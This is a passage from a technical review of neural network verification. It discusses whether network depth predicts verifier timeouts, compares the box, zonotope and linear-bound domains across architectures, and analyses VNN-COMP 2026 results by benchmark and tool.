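| Polynomial degree | 18, 20, 22 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Boundary distance δ | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 5, 4, 1 |

Increasing the hidden layer from 50 to 500 neurons had almost no effect on the average time, which stayed between 6 and 8 seconds. Changes to the geometry, however, caused timeouts. Increasing the degree to 22 caused three, and reducing δ to 0.0001 caused four. A network can therefore become much harder to verify without becoming deeper or wider.

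The comparison of δ values is not perfectly controlled, because ε changes with δ. The centre of the box stays 0.02 from the chosen boundary point, so ε equals 0.02 − δ, and reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.0001 increases ε from 0.015 to 0.0199. The larger input set could loosen the bounds as well as reduce the margin. The exact counts are also uncertain because there are only five instances per setting.

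### Why layer count left the profile

Troxell and colleagues rejected layer count as a measure of difficulty because they judged it too dependent on architecture type. They concluded that depth creates difficulty only through effects that the other measures capture better. They also rejected parameter count, because it does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones, and the total number of nonlinear neurons, because it mostly measures size.

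Depth could still cause timeouts by loosening the bounds. In that case, layer count may add nothing to the predictions of a statistical model that already includes looseness. The 16 MNIST_fc instances with enormous IBP gaps could be an example, if they come from the deepest networks in that benchmark.

The claim that depth works only through the other measures also needs a direct test. Troxell and colleagues explain why they dropped layer count, but they do not report how well the five measures predict timeouts with and without it. Their experiment could not easily isolate the effect of depth, because each constructor has its own range of depths. Comparing deep contractive networks with shallow corner networks, for example, also changes the function and the reason for robustness.

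The measures also overlap. Loose IBP bounds raise both the relative gap and, by widening the neurons' input intervals, the unstable fraction. A small sampled margin raises the relative gap further. Many neurons that IBP counts as unstable may be stable under verifiers with tighter bounds. A correlation with the unstable fraction could therefore come from real phase changes or from loose IBP intervals.

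The constructors produce synthetic networks with deliberate weaknesses for verifiers to overcome, so verifiers' overall solve rates on them do not estimate performance on trained networks. Troxell and colleagues ran everything on a 32-core CPU server, which disadvantages tools such as α,β-CROWN that can bound many branches at once on a graphics processor. They also used few random seeds to limit the amount of computation.

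Despite these limits, the known answers help reveal errors that could otherwise look like differences in speed or precision. Every instance in the main test was robust, but Marabou reported five as non-robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, especially when ε was very close to the exact radius. In a separate test with non-robust networks, they found a bug that made one verifier report false properties as proved, and its developers then fixed it.

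### An experiment that would isolate depth

Papers still attribute failures to depth without a controlled test. *Veriphi* (2026) attributes IBP's failure on CIFAR-10 to errors that grow with depth and input dimension. But it also notes that CIFAR-10 has about four times as many inputs as MNIST and more complex images, and that its experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences. It proposes varying the number of inputs from 784 to 3,072 while controlling for image complexity, but depth needs a similar test.

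One way to separate the causes is to add layers to a network without changing the function it computes. The true margin, the number of linear regions and the effective gradient dimension would stay the same, because they depend only on the function and the input set. The bounds and the number of unstable neurons can still change, so the experiment needs several versions of each network.

| Layers added | Effect on IBP bounds | Effect on stability | What a slowdown would indicate |
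|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that pass values on unchanged | none | none | a cost of depth itself |
| A 45-degree turn followed by the reverse turn | box radius doubles for each pair of values | added neurons stay stable | dependence on box intervals |
| Layers that split stable neurons, as ReluSplitter does | none at the rewritten neurons | more unstable neurons | an effect of instability, including looser linear bounds |

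For the first two versions, each added neuron can compute ReLU(v + B), with B large enough that the ReLU is always active and adds no error, and the next layer can subtract B. The two turns cancel in the true function but double the box, as in the rotation example. Zonotopes and fully back-substituted linear bounds remain exact on the added layers, so a verifier that relies on them should need no extra splits, even if IBP intervals become very wide.

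The experiment should record both the number of branches and the time per branch, because doubling the number of layers can make DeepPoly take up to four times as long to compute a bound, even if the search needs no more branches. It should also record whether the verifier removes the added layers before the search starts, since a verifier that merges them back into one layer doesn't search the deeper network. Li and Nguyen already tested control networks with one extra layer of mostly stable neurons, but a test of depth needs a range of layer counts and must keep the original layers' widths fixed.

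These rewritten networks could show whether depth has an effect of its own, but not how much depth matters after ordinary training. To measure that, researchers could train networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and the same total number of ReLUs, using many random seeds and several training methods. On networks small enough for exact verification, they could set each ε to the same fraction of the true robustness radius. One analysis would estimate the total effect of depth without adjusting for looseness or instability. Another would add those measures and test whether layer count still predicted timeouts on held-out networks. If only the first analysis found an effect, depth would matter mainly because it changes the bounds and neuron stability.

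## Matching the abstract domain to the architecture

A network's architecture might still help a user choose an abstract domain, even if layer count does not predict timeouts. Researchers have paired linear bounds with image classifiers and recurrent networks, zonotopes with transformers, star sets or zonotopes with small controllers, and boxes with networks that had certified training. A proof about the domain supports some of these pairings, and tests of two domains on the same networks support others. For the rest, the only evidence is that someone built a working verifier that way.

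### Is DeepPoly always tighter than a zonotope?

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state that DeepPoly is more precise than zonotopes on neural networks, and build their verifier on it partly for that reason. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, say that linear bounds are "typically" more precise. This qualified claim is correct, since there are counterexamples to the general one.

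At an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u], DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same upper line, but the lower line has slope u/(u − l) in DeepZ and slope 0 or 1 in DeepPoly. When DeepZ maximises a weighted sum of neurons, it sets each neuron's noise term to 1 or −1, which selects that neuron's upper or lower line. DeepZ therefore returns the same interval as back-substitution with a lower slope of u/(u − l) at every unstable ReLU. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) similarly proves that, at every layer, the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope is the same box that Wong and Kolter's fast dual method computes.

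On a ReLU network, the best linear bounds are never looser than DeepZ's, because a verifier that can choose any lower slopes, including those it uses to bound hidden neurons, can always choose the ones DeepZ uses. This guarantee doesn't extend to DeepPoly, which sets its slopes by a fixed rule.

DeepPoly's rule does guarantee that, for the same input interval, its enclosure at each neuron never has a larger area than DeepZ's. DeepPoly's area is (u − l)·m/2, where m is the smaller of u and −l, and DeepZ's is −u·l. On [−1, 3], for example, the areas are 2 and 3.

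The guarantee does not carry over to the output. For the pair of mutually exclusive neurons in VeriStress-GT, DeepZ proved a property that DeepPoly could not prove with its usual slopes. In the two-neuron example from the first section, DeepPoly's lower bound can be better or worse than DeepZ's, depending on how DeepPoly breaks a tie between slopes.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than zonotopes, and part of the evidence comes from CROWN's original tests, where it certified larger perturbations than Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin uses the same lines on ReLUs as the zonotope verifier DeepZ, so the tests in effect compared CROWN with zonotopes, although on only two networks.

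A further complication is that zonotope verifiers use different ReLU rules. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example with inputs between 0 and 1 and

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2 + 1), h2 = ReLU(3·x2 + 1).

The property to prove is that the expression 4.2 − 2·h1 − 0.1·h2, whose true minimum is 0.1, stays positive. AI², an earlier verifier, cuts the zonotope at the ReLU's threshold and then encloses both halves in a new zonotope. The proof fails with this new zonotope and succeeds only if the verifier keeps the two halves separate. DeepZ's parallelogram proves the property with a single zonotope, giving a lower bound of exactly 0.1.

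### Cost on the same networks

In theory, zonotopes and linear bounds take similar amounts of computation. Li and colleagues say the computation for zonotopes grows as L·w³, but the number of noise terms increases from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues count all of these terms and get L²·w³, the same order of growth as for linear bounds.

Measured running times can differ much more. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) ran 750,000 queries on one MNIST network. In each query, an attacker can change a chosen set of pixels arbitrarily. The box domain took 64 minutes and DeepZ took 79 minutes. DeepPoly was 9.54 times slower than the box and 8.08 times slower than DeepZ, or more than ten hours, so they left it out of the main study.

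These ratios depend heavily on the software. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which generates a separate program for each architecture. Scepter works out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them, so the program does little besides arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds. The table compares Scepter with two earlier tools, Neuton and IVAN, on a network with fewer than 10,000 neurons.

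| GPU time per image | Scepter | Neuton | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.030 ms | 0.96 ms | 0.069 ms |
| DeepZ | 0.12 ms | 5.6 ms | 0.19 ms |
| DeepPoly | 0.21 ms | 16.6 ms | 1.7 ms |
| DeepPoly time divided by DeepZ time | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.8 |

DeepPoly takes 1.7 times as long as DeepZ in one tool and 8.8 times as long in another. Neuton takes more than four times as long with the box domain as Scepter takes with DeepPoly. A ratio such as 8.08 therefore describes a pair of implementations on a particular network rather than a property of the domains.

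Network size changes the ratios too. In Scepter, DeepZ took about 4 times as long as the box on the network in the table, but roughly 260 times as long on the two networks where DeepZ was slowest (about 21 seconds per image, compared with about 0.08 seconds for the box).

### Feedforward and convolutional ReLU networks

Linear bounds suit convolutional networks because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer. The verifier can store the layer's few shared weights once, plus one slope per ReLU for each bound. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate this with two convolutions of width 3 and a ReLU layer between them. After back-substitution, the bound on each output involves only five neighbouring inputs, so most coefficients are zero and the verifier doesn't need to store them.

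A zonotope verifier, by contrast, carries its noise terms forward through the network, and every unstable ReLU adds another. This probably explains much of why Scepter could handle larger networks with DeepPoly than with DeepZ within 1,000 seconds per run. DeepPoly finished on ResNet50 (2.9 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million), while DeepZ finished on nothing larger than ResNet18 (558,000).

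These results concern the time and memory needed to compute bounds for tiny perturbations (0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16), so they don't show that DeepPoly could prove robustness on such networks at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use. α,β-CROWN ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16.

Some verifiers reduce computation by mixing boxes with linear bounds. CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the hidden neurons' intervals and linear bounds only for the output. In Scepter, CROWN-IBP took 0.05 milliseconds on the network in the table, a quarter of DeepPoly's time.

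Using boxes for some hidden intervals can make the output bounds much looser in deeper networks, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) found in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They had to use boxes because they divided a network's weights between two GPUs to save memory. They compared the output bounds with CROWN's on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer and perturbations of 0.02.

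| Network | Largest change in a lower bound | Largest change in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256×2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256×4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256×6 | 792 | 750 |

All the bounds remained sound, but a lower bound that is 792 below CROWN's is unlikely to prove anything.

BoxPoly mixes the domains more selectively, using boxes to find ReLUs that are certainly stable and applying back-substitution only to the others. This should lose no tightness on a ReLU network, because DeepPoly uses a hidden neuron's interval only to choose that neuron's lines, and a stable ReLU is linear.

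### Networks with few inputs

Input splitting works best on controllers and other networks with few inputs. Once the pieces of the input region are small enough that every ReLU is stable, zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds are all exact, so the time per piece matters more than differences in tightness.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues show how much speed can matter. They ran the same input-splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from two implementations, Scepter and the library auto_LiRPA, to verify 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With 25 seconds for each property, Scepter processed a median of 6.3 million pieces of the input region per second and solved all 80, while auto_LiRPA solved 12. The domain, network and splitting rule were identical, so the entire difference came from the implementation.

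On a second benchmark, with safety certificates for nine control systems, Scepter was more than three times as fast as auto_LiRPA on the instances both solved. The extra speed made little difference to the number solved, which was 33 of 36 for Scepter and 32 for auto_LiRPA.

This is good evidence for input splitting, but not for choosing zonotopes or star sets, because it used linear bounds. The speed advantage of star sets over Reluplex on ACAS Xu does not support that choice either, because Reluplex is a solver and not another domain. The verifier nnenum uses both zonotopes and star sets. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it switches between fast, coarse zonotopes and slower, more precise ImageStars depending on how complex the current subproblem is. A direct comparison of the domains would require running each with the same splitting rule and equally optimised code.

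### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a state from each step to the next. An LSTM is a recurrent network that computes this state using products such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y). Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so the verifier has to bound it with planes instead of lines, and the best planes have no closed-form formula.

PROVER, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, extends DeepPoly to such products. Like LinSyn, it uses a linear program to fit each plane to sampled points and then shifts the plane to make it sound. It computes several such planes and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the best bound on the property. The mixture remains sound because any weighted average of valid lower planes is a valid lower plane.

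DeepPoly can also cover the audio preprocessing for a speech classifier. PROVER combines the linear steps, such as those in the Fourier transform, into matrix multiplications that DeepPoly handles exactly. Only the squares and logarithms need additional bounds.

Linear bounds have a clear advantage for these products because DeepPoly's two planes can have different slopes, whereas a zonotope that adds one noise term per product has to enclose the surface between parallel planes. But the experiments don't test this advantage. Ryou and colleagues compare PROVER with POPQORN, an earlier LSTM verifier that uses a slower search to find its bounding planes, and report that POPQORN does not scale to speech classification. That result favours PROVER's way of computing planes, but both verifiers use planes, so it doesn't show how well zonotopes would do. LinSyn's more precise planes brought no gain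 on the LSTM that Paulsen and Wang tested.

### Equilibrium networks

The strongest architectural reason for a special domain comes from equilibrium networks. These have no fixed number of layers. They apply one function repeatedly until the state stops changing, and compute the output from the final state, called a fixed point. Müller and colleagues use this example:

s1 = ReLU(0.5·s1 − 0.1·s2 + 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

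s2 = ReLU(0.1·s1 + 0.5·s2 − 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

The network returns class 1 if s1 − s2 is positive. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the state converges to about (0.123, 0.085), so the difference is 0.038.

The number of repetitions the network will need is not known in advance, so a verifier cannot simply propagate a shape through all the layers. Müller and colleagues prove that if the verifier instead applies the function repeatedly until the new shape lies inside the previous one, the new shape contains every fixed point that the input set can produce. Further repetitions keep the shape sound and usually tighten it. The standard analysis of program loops also has to cover all the intermediate states, which makes its result too loose to prove the example.

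The box makes the inclusion check trivial but can be too imprecise. Suppose both inputs in the example can vary by 0.05. Both ReLUs stay active, and the box's radius r satisfies r = 0.6·r + 0.01, so r = 0.025. The box therefore gives a range of −0.012 to 0.088 for s1 − s2, while the true range is 0.015 to 0.062. The proof fails because the box treats s1 and s2 as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

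More precise domains, by contrast, require more computation. The table uses the computational complexities that Müller and colleagues give for a state with p neurons and L repetitions.

| Domain | Cost of the repetitions | Cost of one inclusion check |
|---|---|---|
| Box | L·p² | p |
| Zonotope | L²·p³ | co-NP-complete if exact; at least p⁶ if approximate |
| Linear bounds | L²·p³ | includes a co-NP-hard step |
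| CH-Zonotope | does not grow with the number of noise terms added earlier | p³ |

Linear bounds relate the state to the inputs, so the verifier would have to eliminate the inputs before comparing two sets of states, which is the hard step. CH-Zonotope is a restricted zonotope designed to make this comparison easier. It periodically replaces the accumulated noise terms with a fixed number of new ones, which encloses the old shape in a slightly larger one that is easy to compare. For p = 100, the comparison takes on the order of a million operations, compared with a trillion for the approximate check on an ordinary zonotope.

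The resulting verifier, Craft, was about 100 times faster than the previous best for these networks, handled networks about ten times larger and achieved 25 percent higher certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues also tested the box domain and found it too imprecise to be useful. Both complexity theory and experiments therefore support this pairing.

Inclusion checks can also matter for ordinary networks. In proof sharing, the verifier stores a shape from a hidden layer once it has proved the property for that shape. If a later query produces a shape that lies inside the stored one, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das and colleagues store boxes because they are fast to compare. Their method made verification up to 2.1 times faster on networks where many queries matched a stored box, but gave no speedup on CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, where no queries matched.

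### Transformers

Attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and a zonotope can use the terms those values share. Suppose a = 1 + 0.5·e and b = 1 − 0.5·e, with e between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − 0.25·e², so its true range is [0.75, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.25, 2.25]. Planes that hold for every a and b between 0.5 and 1.5 cannot give an upper bound below 1.25. A zonotope verifier can multiply the two expressions and use the fact that e² lies between 0 and 1 to obtain the exact range.

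DeepT, a verifier from 2021, extended zonotopes to such products and to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. In its developers' tests, it certified larger perturbations than earlier verifiers based on linear bounds. But linear bounds also work on some transformers, as α,β-CROWN's results on the vision transformer in the GenBaB tests and the attention networks in VeriStress-GT showed.

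Two papers from 2026 apply zonotopes to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* verifies the models with the zonotopes in CORA, an existing verifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* builds zonotopes from a network's derivatives and tests them on BERT-tiny, a two-layer model that classifies sentence sentiment, and on GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible next tokens. Computing the derivatives of all these scores would take too long, so the method builds a zonotope for only some of them.

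These zonotopes lack a full soundness guarantee because the method depends on a safety multiplier that its developers chose by testing. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of samples at a perturbation size of 0.002, but some bounds were unsound. A multiplier of 2 produced no unsound bounds in 450 tests but lowered the certified share to 40 percent. Passing 450 tests does not prove that the bounds hold for every input, so these results are weaker evidence than those of a sound verifier.

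### Networks with certified training

Whether the box domain is a good choice depends on how the network was trained rather than on its architecture. Das and colleagues compared the box domain directly with DeepZ by running both on the same networks and pixel queries. The table gives the share of 750,000 queries that each domain proved.

| Network | MNIST, DeepZ | MNIST, box | CIFAR-10, DeepZ | CIFAR-10, box |
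|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified patch training, medium | 92.4% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Certified patch training, large | 88.4% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Certified patch training, convolutional | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 96.8% |
| CURE | 44.5% | 31.5% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Training against attacks | 92.6% | 86.7% | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| Standard training | 96.5% | 89.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% |

Certified patch training teaches a network to withstand arbitrary changes inside a small square of the image. On networks trained this way, the box domain proved at least as many queries as DeepZ in every case. With a second method of generating queries, this held in all but one case, where DeepZ led by 0.6 percentage points.

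The box domain can prove more for the same reason as in the two-neuron example, where DeepZ's parallelograms loosened the lower bound. If training has already made the box bounds nearly exact, tracking the relations between neurons tightens them very little, and the parallelograms only add error.

Certified training does not always make the box sufficient. On networks trained with CURE, a certified method designed for several kinds of perturbation at once, DeepZ proved 12 to 13 percentage points more than the box. The training also has to suit the property as well as the domain. Das and colleagues left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS, two other certified methods, because their verifier proved far fewer of these pixel queries on them.

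The box was usually faster than DeepZ, taking 6 to 39 percent less time on the fully connected networks, but it took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long on the convolutional ones. A box requires less arithmetic than a zonotope, so the software probably caused the slowdown.

### Choosing a domain for each problem

A verifier can choose a domain for each problem instead of using one fixed in advance. Charon, a tool by Anderson and colleagues, learns a rule for making this choice. Charon first searches the input set for a counterexample. If it finds none, the rule selects boxes or zonotopes and the number of separate shapes to keep. If the proof then fails, the rule splits the input set in two, and Charon repeats the process on each half, possibly with a different domain.

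The rule uses four measurements:

- the distance from the centre of the input set to the point where the search came closest to a counterexample
- the margin at that point
- the size of the network's gradient there
- the average width of the input set

Charon multiplies its measurements, none of which describes the architecture, by a learned matrix and converts the results into a choice of domain and a place to split. A small margin, for instance, may require a more precise domain.

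Anderson and colleagues trained the rule on just 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which matrix to try next. They scored each matrix by the total time Charon needed, with a limit of 700 seconds per property. Each property it failed to solve counted as 1,400 seconds.

They then tested the rule on 602 problems from seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including a convolutional one. Charon solved 85 percent more problems than AI² with single zonotopes and 60 percent more than AI² with up to 64 zonotopes. On the fully connected networks, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which splits inputs by a handwritten rule.

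It is unclear how much of this gain comes from choosing the domain. Unlike Charon, AI² can neither split the input set nor find counterexamples, and Charon refuted 123 properties on the fully connected networks alone. On properties that hold, ReluVal solved 35 to 70 percent as many as Charon, but the two differ in their splitting rules as well as their domains. A direct test would run Charon with its domain fixed and everything else unchanged. Still, the transfer from a small aircraft controller to image classifiers shows that a rule can work across very different networks without any information about their layers.

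### Combining domains in one bound

A verifier can also combine domains. In the two-neuron example, the box gives [0, 4] and the zonotope gives [−1, 3], so a verifier that computes both can conclude [0, 3]. For hidden layers, Jordan and colleagues prove that if part of a zonotope lies outside a known box, the verifier can use the box to build a strictly smaller zonotope after the next ReLU than DeepZ would.

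Their dual method, ZonoDual, uses these zonotopes. It gives every hidden layer two copies of its values, one as the output of the layer before and one as the input to the layer after, and adds a penalty when the copies differ. The verification problem then splits into small minimisation problems whose results add up to a valid lower bound. Gradient steps adjust the penalties to raise that bound.

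Each small problem needs a set that contains the layer's possible values. Earlier dual methods used a box, which lets the verifier treat every neuron separately. ZonoDual uses a zonotope, which also excludes some combinations of values that cannot occur. Minimising exactly over a zonotope is NP-hard, so ZonoDual can divide the neurons into pairs. For each pair, the minimum must lie at a corner of a polygon, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. The verifier can check these points quickly.

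In the two-neuron example, the ReLU inputs z1 and z2 must satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which defines a diamond. The largest sum of the two ReLUs at any corner of the diamond is 2, which is the exact maximum and tighter than the triangle relaxation's bound of 3. Jordan and colleagues report tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation in less time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

### Which pairings have direct evidence

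| Pairing | Evidence for the choice of domain |
|---|---|
| Feedforward and convolutional ReLU networks with linear bounds | Direct comparisons of tightness on two networks and of scale on many |
| Few inputs with zonotopes or star sets | No direct comparison with linear bounds under the same input splitting |
| Recurrent networks with linear bounds | Comparisons between ways of computing the planes, but none with zonotopes |
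| Equilibrium networks with CH-Zonotope | Complexity results for inclusion checks, and tests against the box and earlier verifiers |
| Transformers with zonotopes | A reported advantage for DeepT, but linear bounds also succeed on some models |
| Certified training with boxes | Direct comparison with DeepZ, favourable for patch training and unfavourable for CURE |

A network's architecture is most useful for choosing an abstract domain when it requires an operation that some domains cannot do efficiently, as it does for equilibrium networks. It is much less useful for ordinary ReLU networks. Among the fully connected networks tested by Das and colleagues, the better choice between the box and DeepZ domains changed with the training method.

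## What competitions and verifier portfolios show

Das and colleagues ran two domains on the same networks, which researchers rarely do. The VNN-COMP competition compares whole verifiers rather than domains, but on a much wider range of architectures. If architecture determined the right domain, verifiers that use linear bounds should win on some kinds of network, and those that use zonotopes or star sets on others.

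### Scoring and overall results in 2026

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on the 24 benchmarks of the 2026 regular track, which contain 3,373 instances. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points divided by the best tool's points, times 100, or zero if its points are negative. The highest possible total is therefore 2,400, and a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

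| Verifier | Main method | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | several domains | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |

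The last two columns measure different abilities. A verifier can confirm a counterexample by running the network on a single input, so finding one requires no abstract domain. These six tools differ more in proofs than in counterexamples. The lowest number of proofs is 44 percent of the highest, compared with 76 percent for counterexamples. The contrast is even clearer for n2v, a newer tool from the group that develops NNV, which ranked fourth for counterexamples but tenth for proofs.

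The penalty for incorrect results decided third place. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in SafeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, but scored zero because of 86 incorrect results. It also lost its score on another benchmark because of eight incorrect results. Without those 94 penalties, its total would have been about 1,866, ahead of PyRAT. These results are not necessarily false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues also count missing counterexamples as incorrect.

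### Results by architecture

The table counts only proved properties. A dash means the competition report lists no result, either because the tool didn't take part or because it solved nothing.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 |
| Fully connected: SafeNLP | 418 | 418 | 387 | 390 | 254 | 258 |
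| Fully connected: SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 39 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Fully connected: drone stability | 68 | 68 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Convolutional: indoor objects | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 90 |
| Convolutional: CIFAR-100 | 127 | 125 | 88 | 104 | 93 | – |
| Convolutional: TinyImageNet | 139 | 139 | 75 | 100 | 80 | – |
| Convolutional: VGG-16 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Vision transformers | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | – | – |
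| ReLU and sigmoid: image distortions | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 49 | 64 |
| ReLU and sigmoid: computer systems | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 31 | – |
| ReLU, sigmoid, sine and cosine: power grid | 62 | 60 | 34 | 45 | 16 | – |

α,β-CROWN has the highest count, alone or tied, in every row. Across the whole regular track, another tool reported more proofs on only two benchmarks, and neither result is good evidence for a different domain. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox reported nine proofs to α,β-CROWN's eight. But SobolBox infers its answers from sampled inputs, which cannot prove a property, and it also had two incorrect results there.

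The other exception is the vision transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties in about a second each. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100. Its transformer result needs independent confirmation before it can count as an advantage.

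The order does change further down the ranking. PyRAT proved more properties than NeuralSAT on the transformers and the computer-systems networks, and fewer on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the power-grid networks. The order also changed within the transformer benchmark, where NeuralSAT proved about twice as many properties as PyRAT among the first 100 instances but fewer than half as many among the last 100. The benchmark has 100 instances for each of two transformers, so the reversal probably comes from differences between the networks. They differ in depth, patch size and training, and only one had an IBP term in its training loss.

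NNV, which uses star sets, overtook PyRAT on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Star sets may suit deep convolutional networks, or NNV may have used its mode for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues don't report which mode produced these answers.

Differences in verifier performance within an architecture can be as large as those between architectures. Six tools proved almost the same number of properties on ACAS Xu. But on a benchmark for the stability of a drone controller, which also uses fully connected ReLU networks and has only six inputs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties while PyRAT proved none.

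Verification time on a single network can depend heavily on the property being verified. For VGG-16, the perturbations range from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN took roughly 9 to 26 seconds on each of the first 15 instances and more than 1,000 seconds on each of the last three.

No tool proved any property on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose activations take only the values −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, so the scores on this benchmark reflect how well each tool searches for counterexamples rather than its choice of abstract domain.

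### How far bounds alone get

SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits, helps show how much of a verifier's performance comes from its linear bounds. It uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN and solved 1,551 instances, 49 percent of the winner's 3,164.

That figure overstates how well SuperSimple proves properties. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27 percent as many properties (544 compared with 1,982). Part of the gap comes from networks SuperSimple could not handle or did not finish. But on the 16 benchmarks where it solved at least one instance, it still proved only about a third as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

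| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | 21 | 25 |
| ReLU and sigmoid: image distortions | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 14 | 59 |
| ReLU and sigmoid: computer systems | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, splitting was almost unnecessary, and SuperSimple matched or beat every other tool except the winner. On ACAS Xu (five inputs) and the taxiing networks (four inputs), a single bound on the whole input set was not enough for most proofs.

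The zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are weak evidence about CROWN's general ability, because the proposers had already removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of splitting, because α,β-CROWN also uses extra linear constraints and a mixed-integer solver, and it ran on a GPU while SuperSimple ran on a CPU. Still, the two tools share their basic bounds, so most of α,β-CROWN's proofs must depend on something beyond those bounds.

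### Why a tool's rank does not rank its domain

PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but PyRAT proved 708 more properties. Of these, 571 come from benchmarks for which CORA has no results. On the 13 benchmarks where both have results, PyRAT proved 1,015 properties and CORA 878. CORA did better on SAT ReLU, by 50 to 39. The gap between the two tools is therefore due more to coverage and search than to the abstract domain.

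Most of the leading tools also use more than one domain. Vibecheck, which finished within 3 percent of the winner's score, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound on a graphics processor. NNV uses zonotopes to speed up its star-set analysis, and nnenum has added bounds similar to DeepPoly's.

The tools also run on different hardware, because each team chooses among cloud machines of equal cost, some with a graphics processor and some with more CPU cores. In 2026, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple used only CPUs, while the others used a graphics processor.

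A graphics processor isn't always decisive. In 2025, PyRAT came third on a CPU machine, ahead of CORA on a graphics processor, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won that year too, with NeuralSAT second. PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT the following year on new hardware, but the benchmarks had also changed, so the move cannot be credited to the hardware.

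Developers can also tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's team varies its methods between benchmarks, while NeuralSAT's team uses the same settings throughout. The competition results therefore show what experts can achieve with a tool, and a new user may get much worse results.

The choice of benchmarks may favour the winner, α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed seven of the 24, alone or with collaborators. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the team also removed the instances that CROWN-style bounds could easily prove, so the remaining ones test the methods α,β-CROWN adds to CROWN.

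### Verifiers with default settings

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) collected 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and checked local robustness on 100 images for each network. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would, and allowed an hour per instance. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year.

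No verifier was best throughout. The table gives the number of instances solved on ReLU networks with ε = 0.012, out of 2,500 per dataset. The CPU tools had a single core and 3 GB of memory, so they can't be compared directly with the GPU tools.

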